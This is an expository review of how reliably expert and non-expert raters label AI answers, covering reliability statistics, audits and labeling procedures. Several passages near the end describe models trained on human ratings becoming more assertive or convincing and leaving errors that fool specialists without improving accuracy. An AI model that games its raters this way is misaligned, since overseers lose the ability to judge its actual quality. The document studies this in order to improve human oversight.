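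The gap was widest for answers to people with hallucinations (0.60 points) and suicidal thoughts (0.60), and narrowest for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or ADHD (0.46). Jafari and colleagues emphasize that experts disagreed most where mistakes could be most dangerous. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real but small, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.26 points. Comparing two topics from near opposite ends of a ranking of ten also tends to exaggerate the difference.

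### How three clinical outlooks produced the scores

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the ratings. Psychiatrist A first asked whether each answer could hurt someone. Answers that avoided harm generally passed, even if they offered little therapeutic help, and A's scores were the highest overall. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and not try again. B's average score was in the middle.

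Psychiatrist C, who gave the lowest scores on average, emphasized culture and circumstances. An AI has no information about how isolated a user is or what care they can get, so C wanted each answer to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2 for boundaries. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

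Jafari and colleagues consider both positions defensible and see the disagreement as one of values. But the scoring guide also contributed to it. Its description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer" and then mentions overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits only half of that description, and no other score describes it better. C seems to have applied the first half. A clearer guide could have prevented much of this disagreement, but its writers would have had to decide whether an AI must identify itself.

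The harm scores fit the paper's account of C less well. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw more potential for harm than the others, and they take this as a sign of a consistent outlook. They seem to have misread their own scale, on which a 5 means no harm. C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C saw the least harm, and B saw the most. C could still have had a coherent view, since an answer can be both harmless and inadequate, but it isn't the view the paper describes.

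Some scores may also reflect a general impression of the answer more than the quality being scored. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, and the whole panel's scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91. The eight scores therefore contain fewer than eight separate judgments.

The interviews are useful evidence of what the psychiatrists valued, but the researchers used them to explain scores that had already been given, and people can offer plausible reasons for habits they never thought about. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study also can't show whether low marks came from a clinical philosophy or from a personal tendency to mark low.

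### Whether more raters would help

Averaging ratings across a larger panel can produce a stable score, although Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging nor larger panels can resolve such disagreement. The reliability of one psychiatrist's ratings, pooled across all eight qualities, was 0.269. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of nine such raters would reach 0.77. Ratings of boundaries alone would need 32 raters to reach 0.75, which is expensive but possible.

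Even a stable average wouldn't show which outlook is right. The three psychiatrists' average score for boundaries was 3.16, which doesn't settle whether an AI must identify itself. The average also depends on whom the developer hires. Nine psychiatrists like A would give a much higher average score than nine like C, and three people are too few to show how common each outlook is in the profession.

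Jafari and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on such labels would learn the raters' quirks. As with the strict grant reviewers, this is mainly a risk if different people score different answers, because an answer could then lose about 1.7 points on boundaries by going to C instead of A. If raters instead compared answers on boundaries, C would mostly see ties, so C's labels would add little information but would rarely contradict A's.

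Jafari and colleagues also reported a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20 for boundaries, which they describe as worse than chance. Alpha can fall below zero just because one rater is consistently stricter than the others, as C was, so the negative value doesn't mean that the psychiatrists ranked the answers in opposite orders.

The study had no generalists, and laypeople might have agreed with each other even less. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, a single layperson's ratings were far less reliable than those of a rater from a counseling program.

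### Fifteen experts rating counseling sessions

The Japanese study *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2026), by Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, used a larger panel. Fifteen counseling experts rated 18 written sessions in which one AI model played the counselor and another the client. Eight to ten experts rated each session, without a calibration exercise beforehand. The scales came mainly from motivational interviewing, a method in which counselors help people voice their own reasons to change.

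On four of the five scales, including empathy and overall quality, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26, about the same as for the psychiatrists. Kiuchi and colleagues report that averaging raised the reliability to between 0.79 and 0.84. The Spearman–Brown formula gives those figures for 15 raters per session, but each session had closer to nine, for which the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues caution that their figures are not direct estimates for the averages they used.

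Although the experts were inconsistent with one another, they were responding to some of the same things, and their average ratings were still good enough to detect a real difference. They rated the same model's overall quality 0.80 points higher on a five-point scale when it received structured instructions for running a session than when it received a minimal instruction.

The fifth scale, which measured how well the counselor responded when a client argued against changing, remained unreliable even after averaging. The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.03, and the reported figure for the average was only 0.30. The experts said the simulated clients were compliant and repetitive, with little resistance or ambivalence. The counselor therefore had few chances to show this skill. More raters could not have fixed that, so the solution would be more realistic clients.

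### Criteria that experts do not state

Experts may also disagree because they use criteria they haven't put into words. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' descriptions of their criteria could help a model predict their scores. Nine specialists in language technology or information technology scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. They later completed a questionnaire about their background and how they scored qualities such as innovativeness and technical validity.

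Lin and colleagues edited a language model to imitate each expert, using either the expert's background alone or the background plus the stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the model match the expert's exact scores less often for seven of the nine experts, more often for one, and equally often for one. The average exact-match rate fell from 29% to 26%, and to 24% when the researchers also added the experts' explanations of example scores.

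The drops may mean that the experts relied on knowledge they could not express, but several of them were small. If the criteria had no effect, at least seven of the eight changes would still go in the same direction about 7% of the time. The model had only 8 billion parameters and got fewer than a third of the scores right, so it may simply handle longer descriptions badly. The researchers also tried only one editing method. The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have described what they believed by then instead of what they had done.

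When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point. This is one of the few direct measurements of how consistent experts are with themselves, but the percentages could come from as few as eight scores.

Scientists in another study could state most of their criteria in advance. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, had scientists write rubrics before they saw any AI-written papers. The rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses the scientists later identified when they reviewed the papers. They missed some complaints about the writing, such as that a paper didn't guide the reader through its findings. They also missed the most on the papers that drew the most criticism, where a developer would most want them to be complete.

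Experts may also judge an answer by whether it says anything new, without stating that criterion. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared two ways of having a model analyze documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy. One used a single prompt, and the other led the model through steps such as looking for hidden assumptions. AI judges scored the structured version 16% to 32% higher. Of four experts who didn't know which version was which, two preferred the single-prompt version for its concreteness and factual discipline, one preferred the structured version for its depth, and one saw no meaningful difference.

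Those who preferred the simpler version thought the "hidden" assumptions were things everyone in the field already knew. But a point that is obvious to a hand surgeon may be the most useful part of the answer for a patient. Four experts across three fields are too few to show what experts in general prefer.

### Agreement among professional graders

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between professionals on a larger scale. It tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a slide deck. Professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which, and took over an hour per comparison on average. Agreement between graders was 70.8%, and an automated grader's agreement with them was 65.7%.

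The measure gives full credit when two graders reach the same verdict and half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who chose at random among the three verdicts would score 56%. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a coefficient of about 0.34, which is low for people with years of experience in the occupation. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so professionals may agree less as models improve.

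Graders agreed far more in *MKA* (2026), which also tested professional tasks and used the same measure of agreement. They decided whether each piece of work met specific criteria instead of judging it as a whole, and pairs of graders gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. The tasks were different and many criteria may have been easy, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the format. But much of the difficulty in GDPval is deciding what matters most in a long piece of work, and whoever writes a list of criteria makes that decision before grading begins.

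Experts can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), experts in fields such as psychology and communication judged whether chatbot conversations met four criteria. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. They agreed least on whether the chatbot supported a user's learning, which leaves a lot to interpretation.

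HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, falls in between. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement is a kappa of about 0.36. OpenAI's own analysis put agreement at 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives more weight to the rarer verdict. In a newer version, *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians write and revise each rubric together, which may settle some disagreements before grading begins.

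Physicians judging cases in their own specialty did not agree more than other physicians did. This is weak evidence, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

Mental health specialists can agree about suicide risk, the topic that divided the three psychiatrists. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues trained six clinicians to rate 90 simulated conversations with a 30-item form. The clinicians' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. Some of the simulated users showed no suicide risk, which probably made agreement easier. All six clinicians also worked for one company, Spring Health, and may have shared its approach.

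Their scoring guide also settled the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that didn't say it was an AI was rated "suboptimal", with low potential for harm. The clinicians' agreement shows that they could apply this rule, but not that it is right. C might have applied it just as consistently and still objected to it.

### Noise or a difference in values

These studies support two views of disagreement. The first is that disagreement is mostly noise, which a developer should reduce with more raters, clearer questions or better information. The second is that experts want different things from an answer, so averaging their ratings hides a choice between those preferences. Jafari and colleagues favor the second view and recommend keeping each expert's ratings together with a description of their outlook. Both views can be right about different parts of the same dataset.

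Having experts rate the same answers twice would most directly show whether each applies a consistent standard. The psychiatrists and HealthBench's physicians rated each answer only once. Lin and colleagues' small sample suggests that experts' scores can shift noticeably in a few months. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. In cases of atypia, an abnormality that is hard to classify, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

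Researchers can also check whether the rater's identity helps predict the label. It clearly does for C's scores on boundaries. In HealthBench, physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and their strictness on particular criteria seems to explain about another 8%. Discarding the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

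Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the remaining variation, 81.8% of the total, to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to random inconsistency. That figure is too high because it also includes real differences between the answers. If physicians split on 22.5% of cases, disagreement makes up roughly 62% of the total variation, and stable personal standards account for about a sixth of that disagreement. So HealthBench shows little sign of broad differences in outlook like those the psychiatrists described, although its fixed criteria also gave physicians less room to express them.

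Physicians seem to disagree more when a question lacks information than when the medicine is unsettled. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where only the medical evidence was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Psychiatrist B explained that this can happen when two raters imagine different people receiving the same answer. Adding the patient's age or history to the question might then remove a disagreement that looks like a difference in philosophy. However, the link between missing information and disagreement is only a correlation, and it explains about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians may also have applied different criteria to the three kinds of question.

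Even a stable disagreement between experts doesn't necessarily reflect different values. The two physicians in the dose example would consistently disagree with a colleague who had read the new guideline, and treating their labels as a legitimate perspective would preserve their error. Jafari and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing if several psychiatrists described their outlook before rating, and those with the same outlook then agreed with each other more than with the rest.

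Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement also depends on facts that nobody has checked. B predicted that cold answers would drive people away, and C believed that users need a reminder that they are talking to an AI. A trial could give some users answers with the reminder and others the same answers without it, then measure how many kept talking and how many sought professional help. The results might change some psychiatrists' minds. Any remaining disagreement would be about values, such as whether it is worth having more people leave without help so that fewer rely too heavily on a chatbot.

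## Tests that show whether specialists' labels are worse

A developer who employs both specialists and generalists can compare the two groups on the questions they will label. The developer must plan this comparison in advance, because finished datasets rarely contain the necessary records. They typically include the questions, answers and labels, and often timestamps, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they may not reliably identify the raters.

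### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company wants to know whether physicians or generalists should compare its model's answers to health questions. It has both groups judge a random sample of the answer pairs it is about to label, with the same instructions, time and reference material. It also mixes in pairs that test for particular faults and asks raters how confident they are in each label.

| Part of the audit | What it can reveal | What it misses |
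|---|---|---|
| Both groups judge the same pairs | Whether the groups prefer different answers | Which group is right |
| Some pairs return later in reverse order | Unstable judgment, or a habit of picking the first answer | Mistakes a rater makes every time |
| Some pairs have an independently verified right answer | How often each group is right | Mistakes on questions with no settled answer |
| Some wrong answers get a professional format, and some right ones lose it | Whether appearance sways a group | Cues the designer didn't think of |
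| Raters state their confidence | Whether their confident labels are more accurate | Confident mistakes on pairs with no verified answer |

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend running a small pilot first to find out whether disagreements come from the task's design, unclear guidelines or personal judgment. In an audit, one group could look worse only because it read an unclear instruction differently.

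Kraus and Kroll also warn against using stricter rules to remove every disagreement. They describe a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers classified violence on television. The researchers agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would have done.

### Pairs that return in reverse order

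*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their answer. If five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, repeating 5% of them adds only $250 to a budget of $5,000.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats for each rater, which is enough to identify only the most inconsistent people. If someone gives the same label again 80% of the time, the rate measured from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily come out as 65% or 95%. Comparing the two groups is easier because the developer can pool each group's repeats.

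Reversing the order of the answers in repeated pairs also shows whether raters favor a position. Suppose a group changes its mind on 20 of 100 repeated pairs. If the changes were random, raters would have chosen the first position both times on about 10 of the 20 and the second position both times on the rest. If they chose the first position both times on 16, they probably favor whichever answer comes first.

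Having a rater label the same pairs twice can't reveal mistakes the rater makes consistently. If errors are random, a rater who is right 90% of the time and one who is right only 10% of the time both give the same label twice on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²).

### Dividing the variation among items, raters and chance

When raters score single answers, repeat ratings also help explain why the scores differ. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the standard method, which divides the variation in scores among several sources. Some answers get higher scores from everyone, and some raters are more severe and score everything lower. Raters also react differently to particular answers, as when one physician dislikes an answer that the others like. The remaining variation is chance, meaning that the same rater would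 give the same answer a different score on another day.

The variance due to chance is half the average squared difference between a rater's two scores for the same answer. For example, if raters change their score by one point on 30% of repeats and give the same score on the rest, the chance variance is 0.15. Without repeats, chance can't be separated from personal reactions, which is why the HealthBench analysis had to combine them.

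The table shows invented results for two groups.

| Source of variation | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 50% | 30% |
| Raters' severity | 20% | 10% |
| Reactions to particular answers | 20% | 20% |
| Chance | 10% | 40% |

The generalists are erratic, so more time or shorter sessions might help them. Each specialist is consistent, but some are harsher than others, which is mainly a problem if they score different answers. The balance between these problems can also change with the material. The autoscoring paper cites research in which struggling writers needed more essays or more ratings than other students to get reliable scores, so a developer should repeat the calculation for each important kind of question.

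The first row is the easiest to misread, because a preference that all the specialists share, such as for a professional layout, also counts as variation between items. Their 50% therefore doesn't prove that they see more of the real differences in quality.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies the method to experts' errors instead of their scores. According to the paper, if the experts are competent, their errors should depend mainly on what they are rating, not on who is rating it. This seems reasonable, but a cue that misled every expert would produce the same pattern.

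### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

In 2003, David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to score experts when nobody knows the right answers. They argued that a good judge gives different scores to different things and similar scores to the same thing on different occasions. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two:

CWS = discrimination between items / inconsistency on repeats.

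If a rater scores every answer twice, discrimination is twice the variance of the answers' average scores. Inconsistency is half the squared difference between an answer's two scores, averaged over all the answers. The index is better than consistency alone because a rater who gives everything a 5 is perfectly consistent but doesn't discriminate between answers. It also works for preference comparisons if raters use a scale from "much worse" to "much better" and the developer flips the sign of the score when the two answers are shown in reverse order.

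In the next example, a physician and a generalist each score four answers about a drug dose from 1 to 10, then score them again. The physician trusts a withdrawn guideline.

| Answer | Dose | Physician's scores | Generalist's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 2, 2 | 8, 6 |
| B | Right | 3, 2 | 7, 9 |
| C | Wrong | 9, 8 | 3, 5 |
| D | Wrong | 9, 9 | 4, 2 |
| CWS | | 113 | 5.7 |

The physician's index is 20 times as high, although the physician scores every wrong answer above every right one. Weiss and Shanteau recognized that good judges will have a high index but that a high index doesn't prove someone is a good judge. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point about an astrologer whose reasoning is perfectly consistent but unrelated to what happens.

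The index does carry some information about accuracy. Weiss and others later tested it on tasks with known right answers. Its rankings correlated with accuracy at 0.46 among 20 students doing mental arithmetic and at 0.68 among 12 golfers putting at a target. For the golfers, closeness to the group's average was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.89. That measure works when the group is aiming at the right target, but a developer worried about shared errors doesn't know whether the group is.

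Raters' memory of their earlier ratings can also distort the index. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in various weather conditions. The qualified pilots discriminated best between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, and the three groups' index scores did not differ significantly. The index distinguished pilots from geography students only after the researchers added a task that made earlier ratings harder to remember. A developer should therefore look at discrimination and inconsistency separately, and space repeated items well apart.

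### What happens when developers drop inconsistent raters

If inconsistent raters were merely noisy, removing them would leave most majority labels unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people recruited online each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. It was not a study of specialists.

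Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or harm to children. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores on that theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes requests look more harmful.

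They then repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 requests. In the paper's main text, the share of labels that flip when inconsistent raters are removed is given as 18.6%, but that seems to be the sum of both results (28 of 150), so 11% is the better estimate.

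Even the 11% is hard to interpret. Using only a random half of the raters would probably have changed some labels too, especially since Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests. The dataset also has no verified answers, so nobody knows whether the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model.

The larger problem is that their ratio doesn't use repeats. Requests on the same theme can range from nearly harmless to very dangerous, and a careful rater should score them differently. Someone who gives every request about children a 95 and every request about privacy a 30, without reading further, would count as perfectly consistent. Telling apart requests on the same theme raises a rater's CWS but counts against them under this ratio. A developer who used it to filter specialists could remove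 those who pay the most attention to detail.

Ghafouri and colleagues found more direct evidence of inconsistency in PRISM, another dataset, where some people scored the same answer more than once. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of them. Tests that repeat pairs should therefore use ones that a rater could reasonably have an opinion about.

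On PluriHarms, raters' age, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in their ratings. The study did not test subject knowledge, but the result is a reason to measure raters' consistency instead of inferring it from their backgrounds.

### Pairs with verified answers

To find out which group is more accurate, the developer needs independent reference answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) created them for subjects such as law and surgery by taking multiple-choice questions from published materials, keeping one right and one wrong option, and having experts in each field check that one option was still clearly correct. This method is practical and works well for settled facts, but where the right answer has changed, a current guideline or a recent trial is safer to rely on than another expert's memory.

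When a specialist and a generalist judge the same pairs, only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right show who is more accurate. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, only the specialist is right on 30 and only the generalist is right on 50. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time if the two were equally accurate.

Without verified answers, the same test shows only that two raters differ. Kraus and Kroll used it to compare two automated filters on 7,795 questions. The stricter filter flagged 988 questions that the other let through, while the reverse happened for only 23. That difference could not happen by chance, but it didn't show which filter to use. Kraus and Kroll had 80 people similar to the product's users judge 50 of the disputed questions, and most of their judgments supported the stricter filter.

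Verified pairs also show how closely each group's confidence matches its accuracy, and therefore whether the developer can use the confidence ratings to choose which labels to check.

### Answers with altered cues

For the altered pairs, the developer takes a verified right answer and a verified wrong one and writes each in two formats that make the same claims. The professional version has clinical terms, headings and citations, and the plain version uses ordinary prose. A misleading pair shows the wrong answer in the professional format and the right one in the plain format, and a helpful pair reverses this. The drop in accuracy from helpful to misleading pairs shows how much the format sways a group of raters. Each rater should see only one version of each question, since someone who has already worked out the answer will no longer need the format as a cue.

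It is hard to change only the style of an answer. In the experiment on assertive answers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), models told to write cautiously refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, and models told to use complex language made fewer factual errors. Hosking and colleagues had to check 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Editing existing answers by hand would avoid some of these side effects, but someone from outside both groups should still confirm that the claims haven't changed.

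Ordinary attention checks are no substitute for these tests, because a rater can pay attention and still let a bad first impression affect every score. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and raters correctly scored them lower more than 97% of the time. But the raters also marked these answers as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the question.

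This test's main weakness is that its designer has to guess which cues matter. The physicians in the dose example would pass a test of formatting, because a familiar guideline misled them. The test would catch them only if the wrong answer followed the old guideline and the right answer followed the new one. Other alterations would probably mislead generalists more than specialists. One rater in PluriHarms gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and a score of 0 to a similar request in different technical terms. A nuclear engineer would be more likely to see that the two requests are equally dangerous. An audit that included only cues meant to fool specialists would be unfair to them.

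### When generalists would be better overall

Suppose an audit finds that specialists are right on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 60% of misleading ones, while generalists are right on 75% and 72%. These numbers are invented. Which group is better overall depends on the share of misleading pairs in the real work, s:

specialists' accuracy = 90 − 30s

generalists' accuracy = 75 − 3s

Specialists and generalists do equally well when 15 = 27s, so s is about 0.56. Generalists are better only if more than 56% of pairs are misleading.

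| Share of misleading pairs | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 75% |
| 20% | 84% | 74.4% |
| 56% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 80% | 66% | 72.6% |

The developer can't use the audit's average to decide whom to hire, because the audit's designer chose how many misleading pairs to include. To estimate the share of misleading pairs in ordinary work, the developer has to verify the answers in a random sample of that work and count the pairs in which a cue favors the wrong answer.

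Majority voting lowers the threshold. If three raters judge each pair and their errors are independent, specialists' majority votes are right on 97% of ordinary pairs and 65% of misleading ones, and generalists' are right on 84% and 81%. Generalists are then better overall once 44% of pairs are misleading. If specialists all make the same mistakes on misleading pairs, voting doesn't help them on those pairs, and the threshold falls to 38%.

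#### How training could raise the share

Training a model on these labels can increase the share of pairs that are misleading, because it removes the errors that raters notice and leaves many of the ones they miss. In another invented example, a model gives 100 wrong answers, and 20 of them look professional enough to mislead specialists. Each round of training removes 80% of the obvious errors but only 30% of the misleading ones. After one round, 16 obvious and 14 misleading errors remain, so the misleading share has risen from 20% to 47%. After two rounds, it is about 75%. The model makes far fewer mistakes, but specialists are now worse than generalists at finding those that remain.

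Training could also add cues that mislead raters. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave higher quality scores to more assertive answers, with a correlation of 0.68. At any given quality score, Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models tested. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. It fits Wen and colleagues' finding that training on ratings made models more convincing without making them better at the tasks.

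In preference comparisons, a professional format no longer favors the wrong answer once the model writes every answer that way. The format could still inflate scores when raters grade answers one at a time. An audit of last year's answers may not apply to this year's model, so the developer should repeat it with new answers after each major round of training.

### How many verified pairs an audit needs

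Kraus and Kroll report that most language technology studies that give their sample size are too small to support their conclusions. The size an audit needs depends mainly on the difference it has to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point gap on misleading pairs, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is roughly

7.85 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.12² ≈ 240,

with one specialist and one generalist judging each pair. The first number comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection, and the terms in parentheses are the variances of the two groups' results. If both groups tend to find the same pairs difficult, about 160 could be enough. A gap of 5 points, such as 60% against 65%, would take nearly 1,500.

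All 240 have to be misleading pairs. If 20% of the real work is misleading, the developer would have to verify about 1,200 pairs from it to find that many, so creating them takes much less effort. Fewer pairs are needed to show that misleading cues hurt specialists more than generalists. In the example, specialists' accuracy drops by 30 points and generalists' by 3, so about 80 ordinary and 80 misleading pairs would be enough. A developer could therefore learn that specialists are more vulnerable to a cue well before learning whether they are worse than generalists when it appears.

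Each group also needs several raters, because if one specialist judged all 240 pairs, the result would describe only that specialist. If raters' accuracy typically varies by about 10 points around their group's average, then with ten raters per group judging 24 pairs each, those differences would roughly double the variance of the result. The developer would need about 20 raters per group to make up for it.

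Even an audit of this size gives only a rough estimate of the share of misleading pairs above which generalists label better than specialists. With 240 pairs, a measured gap of 12 points has a margin of error of about 8 points. If the specialists' 15-point lead on ordinary pairs is exact, the threshold could be anywhere from about 42% to 81%. A developer can keep the specialists with some confidence if 20% of the pairs in its real work are misleading, but would need a larger audit to decide if the share is 50%.

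## Changes to labeling procedures and the evidence for them

An audit may show that a cue misleads specialists without showing that generalists would do better overall. The developer can then keep the specialists but change who judges what, which question they answer, what they see first, and how it combines their labels. Few researchers have tested such changes on specialists who rate AI answers, and most of the trials measured agreement or cost, not accuracy.

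### Dividing the work by quality

One change is to ask specialists only whether an answer is correct, and to ask generalists whether it is clear and useful. This is meant to help when specialists misjudge what a layperson will understand. For health questions, physicians could reject any answer with a medical error, and people similar to the product's users could then compare the remaining answers.

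The evidence for this division is indirect. SummEval's experts agreed with each other much more than its crowd workers did about facts, but less about relevance. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowd workers' ratings were a better match than experts' ratings for how supported people felt. Neither study combined the two groups' labels in this way or trained a model on the result.

The division also requires the developer to decide what counts as an error. Suppose one answer is complete but hard to follow, and the other is clear but leaves out a rare side effect. If physicians reject any answer with an omission, the generalists never see the clear one, but if physicians reject only answers with dangerous mistakes, the generalists will probably choose it. The developer also has to pay two groups instead of one.

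### Sending specialists the uncertain items

A developer can also have models or cheaper raters label everything and send specialists only the items that seem doubtful. A label adds little information when the answer is already nearly certain, so this should make better use of specialists' time.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* tested a version of this with two education researchers who had spent six months labeling what tutors say in mathematics lessons. They chose among 29 kinds of tutoring move using a codebook, which gave written rules for applying each label. Six language models from different companies used the first draft of the codebook to label 6,595 new remarks. The research team then picked 120 remarks on which the models disagreed. Without seeing the models' labels, each expert labeled 60 of these remarks and explained every choice. Another language model used the experts'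 labels and explanations to revise the codebook.

The team compared this with other ways of revising the codebook, measuring accuracy by how often the six models' combined labels matched the two experts' agreed labels on 4,032 other remarks.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Model's revision, edited by the experts | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7%, depending on the version |
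| Revised from the experts' answers to a model's questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Revised from the experts' labels and explanations | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Written by the experts over six months | about 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

Experts added almost nothing when they edited a model's proposals, which is the way many developers use them. They helped much more when they made their own judgments on difficult cases. The gain was largest for the labels the models had disagreed on most.

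These results don't show that disputed items were the best ones to choose, because no expert labeled a random 120 items for comparison. The experts also completed the three tasks in the same order, with labeling last. They had already learned the material over six months, so a developer starting with new experts would need more than 2.8 hours from each. The same two people supplied the reference labels, so the results show that the revised codebook better predicted their judgments, which may or may not have been right.

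#### Deciding how many items specialists need to label

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a labeling method with a statistical guarantee. A model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts then label a random sample, which the developer uses to estimate how many of the model's mistakes would remain at each possible uncertainty cutoff. The developer chooses a cutoff, and experts label every item that scores above it.

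Suppose the developer has 10,000 items to label and will accept errors on up to 5% of them. If the sample shows that the model makes at most 500 mistakes on the 6,000 items it is surest about, experts need to label only the other 4,000. The developer can set the method so that the final labels have a 95% chance of meeting the 5% limit.

With these settings, the method reduced the number of expert labels needed by 14% for the political slant of news articles, 18% for misinformation, 28% for headlines about global warming and 60% for a large set of photographs. GPT-4o's labels alone would have been wrong on 19% to 38% of the texts. When the method could choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, the reduction for political slant rose from 14% to 42%. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably save more expert labels.

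The guarantee treats the expert's label as correct, so if the experts are wrong on 10% of items, up to 15% of the final labels could be wrong. The method therefore reduces the cost of expert labeling but doesn't correct the experts' mistakes.

Giving specialists only doubtful items has a further risk. In Nakamura and colleagues' study of political texts, specialists agreed with each other much less on the texts that language models disagreed about. If an unclear rule caused the disagreement, a specialist's label reflects only one reading of the rule, so the developer would learn more from the specialist's explanation. Specialists should also check a random sample of the items the models agree on, because the models may share a mistake.

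### Scores or comparisons

Comparisons cancel out differences in how harshly specialists grade, and many developers also believe that people compare answers more reliably than they score them.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested that belief with 33 computer science graduate students and 720 pairs of chatbot answers. Two students judged each pair in both formats at different times, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by picking the better answer and saying how much better it was.

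The students agreed about equally well in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. When Dsouza and Kovatchev used the scores to work out which answer each student preferred, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct comparisons.

But the two formats often gave different results for the same student. The preference implied by a student's scores matched their direct comparison only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate verdict. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be measured here because no student repeated the same format. Students also disagreed with each other on different pairs in each format, and only about a quarter of the most disputed pairs were the same in both. A pair that looks inherently ambiguous may therefore be hard to judge in only one format.

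The students were not specialists in the answers' subjects, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The study also had no verified answers, so it can't show which format was more accurate. Comparisons remain the safer choice when harsh and lenient specialists judge different answers. Scores require a separate judgment of each answer, but they can show that both answers in a pair are bad.

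### Recovering the strength of a preference

A rater who always picks the better answer doesn't reveal how much better it is. *ResponseRank* tries to estimate this from signs of a strong preference that a dataset may already contain, such as response times or agreement among raters.

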